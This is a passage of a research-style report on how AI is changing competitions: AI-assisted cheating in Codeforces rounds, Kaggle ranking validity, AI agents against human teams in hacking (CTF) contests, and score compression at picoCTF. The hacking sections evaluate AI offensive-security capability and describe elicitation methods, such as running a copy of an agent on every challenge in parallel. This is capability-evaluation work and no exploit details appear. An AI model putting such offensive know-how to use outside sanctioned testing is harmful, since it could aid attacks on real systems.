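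Comparing results before and after a model release can understate AI's effect, because setters may change the problems in response. Suppose AI would raise the share of entrants who solve a medium problem from 20% to 30%, but setters respond with problems that are harder for models and somewhat harder for people, and the share ends up at 22%. A researcher who sees a two-point rise may conclude that AI hardly mattered, although it changed both how people solve problems and which problems they get. The average also hides the fact that honest entrants do worse than before.

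Model ratings become hard to compare as well. If a new model scores 2100 on recent rounds, it looks worse than o4-mini, which scored 2300 on earlier ones, but it may be better than o4-mini on the same rounds. Cheating can also lower model ratings by changing the difficulty ratings of problems, which depend on how contestants did in the round. If some contestants submit AI solutions, the problems that AI can solve look easier, and a model gets less credit for solving them.

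### Misleading scoreboards

During a Codeforces round, contestants can see how many people have solved each problem, and they use these counts to decide what to try next. One problem setter whom Pan and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 worried that if a model solved a hard problem early, contestants would attempt it and neglect problems they could solve.

In Global Round 29, problem G, worth 4,500 points, got more solutions than problem F, worth 3,000. Um_nik blamed entrants using AI and wrote that many others had skipped F, and sometimes E, for what looked like "free points" in G. One commenter had skipped both E and F because of the standings and called it "a very stupid decision". Um_nik conceded that setters do misjudge difficulty, so the reversed order alone would not prove that AI was involved. But another commenter reported that organisers had removed most of the cheats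 who solved G. This corrected the ranking but did not restore the time honest entrants had lost on G.

The effect on final places is easier to see, at least for one person. In *Goodbye 2025*, the forum user ink65536 (2026) reported moving up from 3,141st place to 3,017th after organisers removed entrants from the Goodbye 2025 round, so 124 people above this user had been removed. The user blamed AI and put the share at 4.13% of the top 3,000, though it is 3.9% of the 3,140 people who had been ahead. The user inferred the cause, since a changed rank does not show why organisers removed anyone.

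Advent of Code, which publishes small programming puzzles each December, listed the fastest solvers on a global leaderboard for ten years. In 2023, its creator, Eric Wastl, asked people not to use AI on a puzzle until that day's leaderboard was full, because "the leaderboards are for human competitors", according to Wikipedia's article *Advent of Code*. He removed the global leaderboard in 2025.

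Wastl does not mention AI among his reasons for the decision. He writes that the leaderboard was a major source of stress for him, for the site's infrastructure and for many users. Some people took it so seriously that they resorted to attacks that flood a site with traffic, and many wrongly concluded from their times that they were worse programmers than others. He does advise against using AI to solve the puzzles, which he compares to sending a friend to the gym on your behalf.

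AI may have made the global leaderboard less worth keeping, but the stated reasons for ending it would have been enough without AI. Private leaderboards remain, and their members decide whether to allow AI. In the first year without the global leaderboard, more than 221,000 people solved at least half of the first day's puzzle, according to Advent of Code (2025).

### When everyone may use AI

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, does not ban AI. Entrants build programs that predict withheld answers, and the best predictions win medals. AI could make Kaggle's rankings less informative if it helped weaker entrants so much that past success no longer predicted future success.

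*Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) measured how well Kaggle credentials predicted results across 444,698 participations. It compared competitions that ended between 2018 and September 2022 with those that ended between 2023 and 2025, leaving out the quarter in which ChatGPT appeared. Lifetime tiers (Expert, Master and Grandmaster) explained little of the variation in results within a competition even in the first period, and their share fell by about a fifth in the second, from 5.9% to 4.7%. Recent medals kept their predictive value better. In the earlier period, an entrant with one medal less than a year old finished 10 to 12 percentile points higher than an entrant with none, and most of the predictive value of recent medals remained in the AI era.

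Kaggle medals from competitions in which people upload their predictions lost most of their value as predictors of results after ChatGPT, but AI was not the main reason. Years earlier, Kaggle had begun phasing out these competitions in favour of ones in which it runs people's code on hidden data. Few new medals were awarded in the old format, so the existing ones grew older, and Yao attributes about half of the decline to this ageing.

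Yao also used an index to look for an AI-like way of working, marked by fewer submissions, fewer same-day resubmissions and a stronger first attempt. He found no shift at ChatGPT's release that stood out from earlier fluctuations. Like the pacing measure on Codeforces, the index reflects how people worked, not whether they used AI, which Kaggle does not record.

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, offer a theory of when such rankings would fail. In their model, a contestant's average result is

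ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ)

Here a is creative effort, θ is the contestant's skill, b is routine effort and γ is the capability of AI. Skill affects only the first term and AI only the second. Once γ is large enough, all contestants do best by putting all their effort into routine work, so the ranking no longer separates skilled contestants from unskilled ones.

To test the model, Qiu and colleagues used a language model to classify the techniques in nearly 1,500 Kaggle scripts. Stronger contestants used a greater number of creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of routine ones. These results fit the model's account of weak AI, but they cannot test its prediction about strong AI because the scripts predate ChatGPT. Yao's results suggest that Kaggle had not reached the point of collapse by 2025. The model also assumes that AI helps only with routine work, which became harder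 to believe after AI won both AtCoder finals in 2026.

Comparisons of Kaggle's results before and after ChatGPT are partly comparisons between different groups of people. Kaggle's membership grew from 4.2 million in March 2020 to 13.3 million in May 2023. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) links the surge to the pandemic and later spikes to events such as Google's free AI courses. Only 7.8% of people who had competed before ChatGPT without winning a medal competed again in the AI era, compared with 56.6% of those with six or more medals.

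## How have AI agents done against human hacking teams?

In spring 2025, AI agents beat most human teams in the easier hacking contests, but an agent from a leading laboratory solved no challenges in two of the hardest. By November 2025, an agent had won a small university contest. In 2026, one system finished first of 688 teams in an open contest, and another finished 18th of 21 in a final for elite teams. Nearly all these contests were jeopardy-style, and the agents' own developers reported most of the results.

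### Two contests in March 2025

The fullest record comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. It worked with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, to open two contests to AI teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results.

The first contest, "AI vs. Humans", ran for 48 hours on 14–16 March 2025 and had 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Palisade chose these fields because an agent could solve such puzzles without connecting to another computer. Palisade set the difficulty so that its own agent, React&Plan, would solve about half.

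The puzzles turned out to be too easy. React&Plan solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse: solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 | 20 of 62 | 859 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
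| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade's Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

CAI placed 20th, which put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams but the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one puzzle.

Accounts of this contest differ on the number of AI teams. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts eight, while Petrov and Volkov of Palisade list six teams running seven agents. Palisade's count is safer to rely on because it co-organised the contest and names every agent. Anthropic reports that Claude finished 30th with 19 puzzles solved, which matches the entry called FCT.

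The one puzzle that no agent solved was also the hardest for people, with only about 14% of the human teams solving it. On the others, the agents were about as fast as the best human teams. Petrov and Volkov were impressed that people could keep up and asked the players how they did it. The players credited years of experience and familiarity with the standard techniques.

Cyber Apocalypse, held on 21–26 March, was much larger and more varied, with 62 puzzles and 8,129 human teams. About two-thirds of the puzzles required an agent to interact with another machine. Palisade had not built its agents for that, and they solved between two and five puzzles. CAI solved 20 and came 859th, roughly the top fifth of the 3,994 teams that solved anything.

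That rank understates what CAI could do, because its developers, at the Spanish company Alias Robotics, switched it off after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) gives its score in flags, 30 of 77, because some puzzles had more than one.

### Turning solve times into a time horizon

We can learn little about ability from CAI's 20 puzzles without knowing how hard they were. Petrov and Volkov measured difficulty by how long the puzzles took people, using a method from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long people take to do tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate.

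Hack The Box records when each participant first downloads a puzzle's files or starts its server, and when they submit the flag. The puzzle's length is the median time between the two. The agents' time horizon is the puzzle length at which their success rate falls to 50%. For example, if agents solved 70% of half-hour puzzles, 50% of one-hour puzzles and 30% of two-hour puzzles, their time horizon would be one hour.

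Petrov and Volkov also found that agents in Cyber Apocalypse had a 50% success rate on puzzles that take people roughly an hour, which matched METR's estimate for software engineering from the same spring. Petrov and Volkov write that agents can "reliably" solve puzzles of this length, but a 50% success rate is not reliable in the ordinary sense.

The estimate is rough for other reasons too. The clock keeps running while a person sleeps or works on another puzzle, which makes puzzles seem to take longer than they do. But only people who solved a puzzle have a solve time, so a puzzle that only experts solved can seem quick. CAI's early exit probably lowered the estimate, since it might have solved more puzzles in the remaining days. Petrov and Volkov repeated the calculation with stricter and looser definitions of a human expert, and the results stayed within the same order of magnitude.

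### Do open contests bring out more ability?

Palisade's main argument is about how to test AI. A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and software around it, and researchers underestimate a model when they do a poor job of *elicitation*, the work of getting the best out of it. Meta, for example, reported that models succeeded on 5% of one class of memory-error tasks and 24% of a harder class. Google's Project Zero raised these figures to 100% and 76% with simple changes to the agent. On another set of hacking puzzles, the original testers reported success rates of up to 40%, and Palisade reached 92% after five weeks of work.

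Petrov and Volkov conclude that a single in-house team is a poor judge of what a model can do. They propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for whoever gets the best performance from AI on a task. Their prizes totalled $7,500. A contest also provides data on thousands of people at no extra cost.

In the Cyber Apocalypse competition, Palisade's own agents solved five of the 62 puzzles, but an outside team's AI solved 20. Palisade would have underestimated what AI could do if it had relied only on its own agents.

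The AI vs. Humans results are less clear. Palisade entered an off-the-shelf copy of Anthropic's Claude Code with instructions for solving CTF puzzles. It finished one place behind CAI, whose developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent. The developer of imperturbable spent 17 hours on that agent, which also solved 19 puzzles. Either most of the ability came from the underlying models, or the puzzles were too easy to separate good agents from very good ones.

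Open contests can underestimate what AI can do, just as laboratory tests can, and one reason is that the most capable developers may not enter. Palisade invited nine start-ups that sell AI hacking tools, expecting them to want the publicity, but none took part. The only start-up that entered, Alias Robotics, had approached Palisade on its own initiative. Two of the other entrants were individuals.

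### From school puzzles to the DEF CON qualifier

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in the first half of 2025, and it did much worse in the harder ones. In picoCTF, which is aimed at secondary-school pupils, Claude solved 32 of 41 puzzles and came 297th of 10,460 teams. At PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier in April, it solved none. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none, so Claude's score there shows only that it was not among the stronger teams.

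Anthropic's account also supports Palisade's point about elicitation. During picoCTF, Claude was slowest when a researcher pasted the puzzles into a chat window. It went much faster once it could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard security tools.

Two of the seven were defence contests, in which student teams keep a network running while hackers working for the organisers attack it. Claude came 10th of 28 in a regional qualifier in February and 6th of 9 in the regional final in March. Both ranks overstate its ability relative to the human teams, because the attackers went after Claude less aggressively in the qualifier and it did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras in the final. However, an outdated tool hampered Claude in the qualifier, which may have lowered its rank there.

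### Late 2025

On 15 November 2025, an autonomous system won a four-hour hacking contest at Florida State University. *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) describes its authors' system, which combined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model anyone could pay to use, with mostly ready-made security tools. The system scored 215 points, while the top two human teams scored 205 and 200. Twenty-two teams solved at least one puzzle. Most of the students had taken the university's course in offensive security. The system's developers are associated with that course but did not write the puzzles.

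They are cautious about the result because it comes from one event with a narrow margin. In their later tests, the same setup gave different outcomes on five of 15 puzzles from one run to the next. With 15 points between first and third, a rerun could easily have ended differently.

Five days later Hack The Box opened NeuroGrid, a larger contest in which AI teams and human-only teams worked on the same 36 puzzles. CAI won the AI bracket with 41 of 45 flags. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that the best human team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI team solved 32. There were three puzzles that no AI team solved. These results do not support the conclusion of CAI's developers that jeopardy contests have become "a solved game" for well-built agents.

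The AI teams weren't fully autonomous, since the format allowed human oversight. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes running the agent that came fifth, with 38 flags. The developer solved no challenges by hand, but restarted the agent when it stopped and prompted it to try something new when it gave up.

Averaged over the puzzles, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but among the top 5% of each group it was only 1.69 times. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each puzzle and then averaged the ratios, so a puzzle that hardly anyone solved counts as much as one that hundreds solved. If three of the 120 AI teams and six of the 958 human teams solve a puzzle, the ratio is 4. The teams also chose their own bracket, and people who build an agent are probably more committed than the average entrant. Hack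 The Box also sells training in using such agents.

A cleaner comparison comes from a 24-hour contest on a university campus, with 17 new puzzles. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) tested four agents there with three Claude models each, for a total of 12 configurations. Each configuration had up to three attempts per puzzle, with a fixed budget per attempt.

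The strongest agent, a commercial security agent using Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 puzzles for 4,900 of the 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. Its model fees were about $96. Claude Code with the same model would have come third. With Haiku 3.5, an older and cheaper model, the commercial agent scored only 1,100, so the model mattered at least as much as the software around it. On the human teams, 41 of the 95 participants had access to an AI assistant that ran on the same models.

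### Open contests in 2026

At the BSidesSF contest in 2026, a system from the company Veria Labs finished first of 688 teams, solving all 52 puzzles. It runs several models on each puzzle in parallel, and a coordinating program passes useful findings between them. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that the public standings confirm the rank, but that 16 teams had the same maximum score and only the tie-breaking rule separated them. The claim that the agents did the work comes from Veria Labs itself.

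The Codegate final in Seoul in July had a much harder field. Its 20 human teams came mostly from an online qualifier that drew 3,333 people. KAIST, a South Korean university, and the forum behind Codegate built an agent that competed as a guest, without human help. It came 18th in the team division, as 김 (2026) reported in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*. It came second when measured against the junior division, which is for individuals under 19.

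A subheading in 유 (2026), *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, credits the victory to combining several AI models. The agent's 18th place therefore probably shows how one university's agent did against skilled people who also used AI, and we can infer little from it about how the same people would do without AI.

Teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark could register accounts for their agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had such an account, but agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points. AI probably contributed more than this, since a person can submit a flag that an AI model found.

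### Fast starts

Agents often climb the ranking early and then fall back, as the table shows for contests where an agent's position during the event is known. Developers reported all the results except the one from Codegate, where 김 noted the scores on the first day.

| Agent | Contest | Early position | Final rank | How long the agent ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | AI vs. Humans | 6th within 3 hours | 20th | 3 of 48 hours |
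| CAI | Cyber Apocalypse | 22nd after 3 hours | 859th | 3 hours |
| Claude | Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 4th within an hour | 39th | Whole contest |
| CAI | Dragos, on industrial systems | 1st after 7–8 hours | 6th | 24 of 48 hours |
| KAIST's agent | Codegate final | 7th after 4 hours | 18th | Not stated |

CAI's developers say it fell in the rankings because they paused it. That explains much of the drop at Cyber Apocalypse, but less of the drop at the Dragos contest. There, CAI reached 10,000 points in 5.4 hours, about ten minutes before any human team. It solved its last puzzle after 20 hours and ran until hour 24 without solving another. Three human teams finished exactly 1,000 points ahead of it, the value of a puzzle that CAI could not solve. Claude also kept running at Airbnb's contest, where it solved 13 of the 30 puzzles in the first hour and only two more in the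 next two days.

A better explanation is that agents are fast at the puzzles they can solve. Developers can run a copy of an agent on every puzzle at once, and no one has to read output or type commands. Among the top 5% of each group at NeuroGrid, AI teams solved puzzles about four times as fast as human-only teams. Once the easier puzzles are solved, speed no longer helps, and people catch up by continuing to work.

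The scoring can exaggerate an agent's early lead. At Codegate, a puzzle lost value as more teams solved it. If each puzzle started at 500 points and fell to 100 once many teams had solved it, an agent that solved ten easy puzzles in the first hour would have 5,000 points at that stage but only 1,000 by the end. A team that solved three puzzles no one else could solve would finish with 1,500. A Codegate official also said that many teams had solved puzzles but were still checking their answers before submitting them, so the early ranking partly reflected who submitted first.

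The Florida State contest lasted only four hours, and the winning system recorded its last solve with seven minutes left. Hugglestone and colleagues attribute the win to the system's speed and its persistent retrying after failed attempts.

### Puzzles that are hard for agents and easy for people

Tang and colleagues found that agents did best on puzzles that could be solved by writing and running a program. Most cryptography puzzles are of this kind, and 75% of the agent configurations solved one of them, compared with 51% of the human teams. But in reverse engineering, the agents' solve rate was about ten percentage points lower than people's.

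Agents often got stuck on things a person would barely notice. One reverse-engineering puzzle was a program that opened a window and asked for a password. The agent's environment had no display, so the program wouldn't start, and the agent spent its whole budget trying to fix that. Two of the four agents failed both web puzzles with every model, largely because their tools could not keep up an ongoing exchange with a website.

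Agents also lose track of their task. In the regional defence contest, one server showed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. The fish were drawn in text characters, which filled the limited amount of text Claude can take in at once. Software then summarised that text for a fresh copy of Claude, which no longer had the goal of logging in, and Claude never got into the server.

Other failures come from not recognising the flaw. Shapira describes a 2026 study in which the best agents solved 19 of 30 new web puzzles. The planning part of the system identified the right kind of flaw in 23 puzzles, and the agents failed to solve only four of those. The seven puzzles whose flaws no agent recognised included some with flaws in a website's business rules, which are visible only to someone who understands how the site is supposed to work.

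Many of these failures are small, so a little human help can make a large difference. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the strongest agent to guide it on its five unsolved puzzles. For the password program, a person told the agent to study the code without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code. The agent solved that puzzle and one other, which raised its score to 5,700, above every human team.

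By this report's definition, AI alone was not yet decisive in that contest. But the comparison is biased towards the human-AI pair, because the developers knew which puzzles the AI had failed to solve and had extra time to work on them.

All of these failures involve models from 2025 or early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test AI hacking.

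## What happened to hacking contests once entrants had AI?

The top fifty teams in the 2026 picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's hacking contest for students, all finished with the same score. A year earlier, first place finished 1,500 points ahead of fiftieth. AI agents are the most likely cause, though nobody recorded who used them. Players at other contests describe a similar change in the same months. Some harder contests still separate strong teams from weak ones.

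### Six years of picoCTF

CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security institute, has run picoCTF since 2013 and has kept its platform open all year since late 2020. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines the platform's records of the six annual contests held since then. The latest drew 14,286 people, including 4,338 middle and high school students. The table shows the results of teams ranked 6th to 50th, which normally solve most but not all of the challenges.

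| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th | Teams that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The contest lasted 14 days through 2024 and 10 days in 2025 and 2026. The organisers expanded the set of challenges in 2022, so that year's points gap is not comparable with the others. In 2026 only finishing time separated the top fifty, and one team solved every challenge in under eight hours.

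Kearns and colleagues also measured the time from the contest's opening to the first solve of each hard challenge. The median was around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025, and 5 minutes in 2026. The 2026 mean was 29 minutes, so a few challenges must have taken much longer. But a first solve depends only on the fastest of thousands of teams, so a handful of good agents could have produced these times.

The results of ordinary entrants show more clearly how far AI had spread. The overall solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% in earlier years to above 18%. Among active first-time entrants, 20–26% solved at least one hard challenge in 2021, 2023 and 2024, but nearly half did in 2026. Nearly a quarter solved three or more in 2026, compared with 6% in 2021. The share of US middle and high school teams that solved at least one hard challenge rose from about one in five to half in a single year.

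### Easier challenges, leaked answers or stronger entrants?

Kearns and colleagues could not see what software people used, so they argue by elimination. They reject three other explanations and conclude that AI is the most plausible main cause.

The organisers say that the challenges did not get easier, because their complexity and calibration stayed the same. That is their own judgement, and the table shows how much the choice of challenges can matter. Between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the solve rate of the teams ranked 6–50 rose by 21 points, more than it rose in 2026. The median time to a first hard solve also varied from 40 to 340 minutes over the earlier years. Newcomers, schoolchildren and champions all improved, as they would have if the challenges had been easier.

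Two things still count against this explanation. Half of the hard challenges were solved within five minutes of the opening, which leaves a person little time to read a challenge and download its files, let alone solve it. The top of the scoreboard also filled up at BSidesSF in March 2026, a contest with different organisers, where Veria Labs' agents came first and 16 teams had the maximum score.

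The case against leaked answers as the explanation is stronger. Kearns and colleagues say that when solutions leaked in the past, a cluster of weaker teams solved the challenge late. In 2026 the fast solves came at the start, on new challenges, and scores bunched together at the top. Leaks may still have inflated the solve rate among lower-ranked teams, since people share answers with or without AI. In camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), an organiser of BYUCTF, another student-run contest, describes entrants who opened a second team to get around the limit on guesses.

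The paper's argument against stronger entrants as an explanation is flawed. The paper argues that a more talented field would have improved across the board, whereas newcomers did much better and returning players slipped. But it measured returning players by percentile, the share of the field that a person beats. Stronger newcomers would automatically lower returning players' percentiles, so this explanation predicts the divergence.

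The school results are better evidence that AI played a part. The proportion of US school teams that solved a hard challenge more than doubled in one year, which seems unlikely to have come from training or recruitment alone. However, the mix of teams may also have changed. Anthropic counted 10,460 teams in the 2025 contest, while Kearns and colleagues count 2,978 in 2026. The two may have counted differently, but if many casual teams stayed away, solve rates would have risen even if no team had improved. This could not explain the tie among the top fifty.

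There is also some direct evidence of AI use. The 2026 logs contain automated scans and floods of wrong flags, sent faster than a person could type them. Some entrants, several of whom were contesting a disqualification, told the organisers that their agents had found fake flags on websites and submitted them unchecked. Kearns and colleagues treat this evidence as preliminary and do not say how many entrants were involved, so it shows that some people used agents but not that enough did to affect results across the whole field.

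The study has no comparison group. CyLab could give the same new challenges to a supervised group without AI during the online contest. If that group also solved nearly everything, the challenges were easy. The closest comparison so far is the in-person final of LakeCTF, a Swiss contest, where ten teams competed without language models. An organiser told EPFL (2026), the university that hosts it, that differences in skill had become visible again. However, those were elite teams working on different problems.

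### Did returning players stop learning?

Kearns and colleagues followed people who competed more than once on the same account. Of those who returned before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. The researchers suggest that some of the later group relied on AI and did not develop the skills themselves.

With 800 people in the earlier group and 3,824 in the later one, chance could account for only about three of the 43 points. But a percentile depends on how everyone else performs. Suppose a student solves 12 challenges in her first year and beats half the field. The next year she solves 16 but beats only 40%, because many newcomers have agents that solve 20. The study would count her among those who did not improve, even though she solved more challenges.

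Before AI, returning players had an edge over the newcomers who make up most of the field each year. AI agents can erase that edge even if returning players learn as much as before. Kearns and colleagues accept that a stronger field explains part of the 43-point drop but say it can't explain all of it. They don't calculate how much it could explain.

The earlier group is also an odd baseline because all 800 people in it moved from the 2021 contest to the 2022 one, which had the expanded set of challenges and a larger beginners' track. Perhaps 84% was unusually high because the new set suited people who already knew the platform. The later group includes anyone whose second contest was after 2023, so it should cover 2024, when first-time entrants were no stronger than in 2021.

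Knowing the share of returning players who improved between each pair of years would help separate these possibilities. If that share had already dropped by 2024, newcomers with agents could not be the reason, and the 2022 baseline or AI's effect on learning would be better explanations. If it dropped only in 2026, the stronger field would explain most of the drop.

### Why 2026 and not 2023?

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so entrants in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 contests could all use chatbots. The results in the table show no steady trend between 2022 and 2025, although Kearns and colleagues describe a shift that began in 2023, and people did solve a growing share of the hard challenges on the first day. The newcomers of 2023 and 2024 looked almost identical to those of 2021, so access to a chatbot was evidently not enough to change the overall results.

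One reason is that early chatbots could not solve the hard challenges. kabir.au's essay *The CTF scene is dead* (1 May 2026) is by a player who placed in the world's top ten with the team TheHackersCrew. He writes that after GPT-4 came out, he could paste a medium cryptography challenge into ChatGPT and return ten minutes later to a solution, but hard challenges went mostly untouched. The picoCTF figures mainly track hard challenges, so they would have missed much of AI's early effect on medium ones.

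He dates the break to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, used with the company's command-line agent, Claude Code. It became easy to write a program that fetched every challenge from the contest website and started a separate copy of Claude on each. A team could run this for an hour and then work on the challenges it hadn't solved. By his account, GPT-5.5 later made many of the remaining hard challenges solvable this way too.

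Another account puts the change at about the same time. In sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026), the organizer in charge of challenges for RITSEC, a university contest, describes competing in the DiceCTF qualifier several weeks earlier. Afterwards, the organizer's friends agreed almost unanimously that nobody could place well there without some use of AI.

Because picoCTF is held once a year, its results can't confirm which model caused the break. The change could have come at any time between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and the agent that won at Florida State University in November 2025 ran on Sonnet 4.5, which predates Opus 4.5. Model capability also can't fully explain the break. Claude could already solve most of the 2025 picoCTF when Anthropic's staff ran it, yet the results of ordinary entrants changed little that year. Few beginners would have known how to set it up with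 the security tools that made it fast. Better models and ready-made agent software both arrived over the following year, and their effects can't be separated with the available evidence. Both fit the timing of the break better than access to chatbots does.

Hack The Box releases computers with deliberate flaws, called machines, and players race to take full control of them. In Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026), a security professional studied the winning times for 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. Winning times fell by 16.5% a year over the whole period, and the median time at every level of difficulty was lower after ChatGPT's release than before.

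| Level | Median before ChatGPT | Median after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 54.8 minutes | 28.9 | −47% |
| Medium | 106.0 | 72.5 | −32% |
| Hard | 261.1 | 191.1 | −27% |
| Insane | 926.6 | 302.5 | −67% |

A steady decline would also produce a drop like the one the author takes as a sign of AI. The midpoints of the two periods are about 4.3 years apart, and at 16.5% a year, times would fall by about 54% over that span (1 − 0.835^4.3). The medians at three of the four levels fell by less than that. The estimate is crude because the 16.5% rate includes the years after ChatGPT, but it means that a break in 2022 is not needed to explain the medians.

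The author also rules out growth in the number of players, arguing that it would speed up all levels equally and that the fall grew with difficulty. But the fall shrank from easy to medium to hard, and the large fall at the top level rests on only 15 recent machines. Better tools and more players may well account for most of the trend up to 2025. The data stop in October of that year, so they cannot show whether a break came afterwards.

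### Do open contests still measure skill?

The essay on kabir.au argues that AI now does enough of the easy and medium work for a ranking to measure how well a team runs its agents and how much it can spend on them, alongside or above its security skill. It does not claim that AI can solve every challenge. The writer adds that such a ranking is not a good test of skill with AI either, because most of the software for running agents is free to copy.

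Michael Debono of OtterSec, a security firm that helps to pay for contests, thinks the jeopardy format itself is at fault. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), he writes that a team either solves a challenge or does not, so once AI solves most challenges, teams are separated by luck or by how much computing they can buy. He reports that the gap between the best team and the rest of the top ten has been narrowing at events of every level. LakeCTF's organisers write in *The no-LLM policy* that the most competitive strategy is now to improve one's agents rather than study a field of hacking.

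The leading teams at BSidesSF tied on 6,244 points (CTFtime, *BSidesSF CTF 2026*, 2026). Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a first-hand account by a firm whose staff attended, reports that speed decided the order, which favoured teams that could afford to run more agents. But ties are not new at easier events. At SwampCTF in March 2025, the top three of 750 teams all scored 5,295 points (CTFtime, 2025).

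Not every contest in 2026 ended in a tie. In May, the winner of TJCTF, a contest set by high-school students, scored 15,478 points and the runner-up 14,486 (CTFtime, 2026). In February, 710 people solved at least one of the 12 challenges in a week-long reverse-engineering contest, but only 20 solved them all (Crackmes.one, 2026). According to Include Security, the hardest events, such as hxp and DEF CON, were still mostly resistant to AI in the spring.

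The kabir.au essay answers that last point. Elite finals admit very few people, and teams reach them through easier qualifiers. If agents decide the qualifiers, some of the people best able to solve the remaining hard challenges never get to try them. This is persuasive up to a point, but it assumes that the strongest players will refuse to use agents. If they use them too, they may still qualify. Help Net Security noted that at Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark event, the teams most in need of help mostly did not use agents, unlike the leaders. At least where teams declared their agents, AI was not simply raising weak teams to the level of strong ones.

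A scoreboard can therefore still rank teams by ability after it has stopped ranking people by what they can do unaided. Open contests never measured unaided skill cleanly. BSidesSF doesn't limit team size, so a team of thirty already had an advantage over a team of three. A beginner can now get a similar advantage by paying for AI, and spectators and employers cannot tell when someone has done so.

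The effect on learners may matter more than the effect on champions. The essay compares contests to a ladder that beginners used to climb by solving a little more each year and seeing the result. With agents ranked above them, beginners have a reason to use one before they have learned to do the work themselves. A challenge author on Hacker News recalls spending hours on a problem with teammates, and says that now someone joins, gives the problem to an agent and returns with a flag they can't explain. The picoCTF entrants whose agents submitted fake flags were in a similar position.

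Players disagree about whether AI has spoiled the contests. cryptax's *CTFs and AI* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents to the Ph0wn contest's feedback form had no grudge against AI, including 30% who just wanted to win, with or without it, and 30% who picked a few challenges to learn from and took their time. The form could only reach people who had turned up, while essays about quitting come from people who have left. In *AI Ruined CTFs*, for example, Van Der Walt describes taking up hacking contests through picoCTF in 2019 and now stepping away. Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn’t Dead* (2026) is optimistic, but the company sells such contests.

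The kabir.au writer also says that large teams, including TheHackersCrew, have stopped playing, play with fewer people or struggle to reach the top ten. This matches CTFtime's mid-March 2026 ranking, in which only two of the previous year's top ten teams were still in the top ten and TheHackersCrew was not. But a ranking that early in the year covers only a few events, so a team that had not yet played much would be missing whether or not AI was the reason. A fairer test would compare full-year rankings and measure the turnover against that of years before AI.

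He also mentions that some of the best contests, such as Plaid CTF, no longer run. CTFtime (2024) lists 486 teams for April 2024, and a team's page on CTFtime gives 4 April 2025 as the start of the next edition. No 2026 edition appears to have taken place, but the organisers have given no public reason, so the link to AI is a guess. The team behind Plaid CTF was still competing in August 2025, when it won the DEF CON final for the fourth year in a row, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight*.

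## Can AI forecast events as well as the best people?

Professional forecasters clearly beat the best bots in three of the four Metaculus tournaments held between mid-2024 and mid-2025. In spring and summer 2026, their lead was too small to distinguish from luck. Over the same period, bots rose to the top of tournaments open to the public. AI is therefore roughly as good as the best forecasters on questions about the next few months, but not clearly better.

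### How Metaculus compares bots with professionals

Bots enter Metaculus's contests openly, whereas in most programming and hacking contests nobody can be sure which entrants used AI. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts, and all the questions concern future events. Metaculus has compared bots with professionals over six seasons, using nearly the same method.

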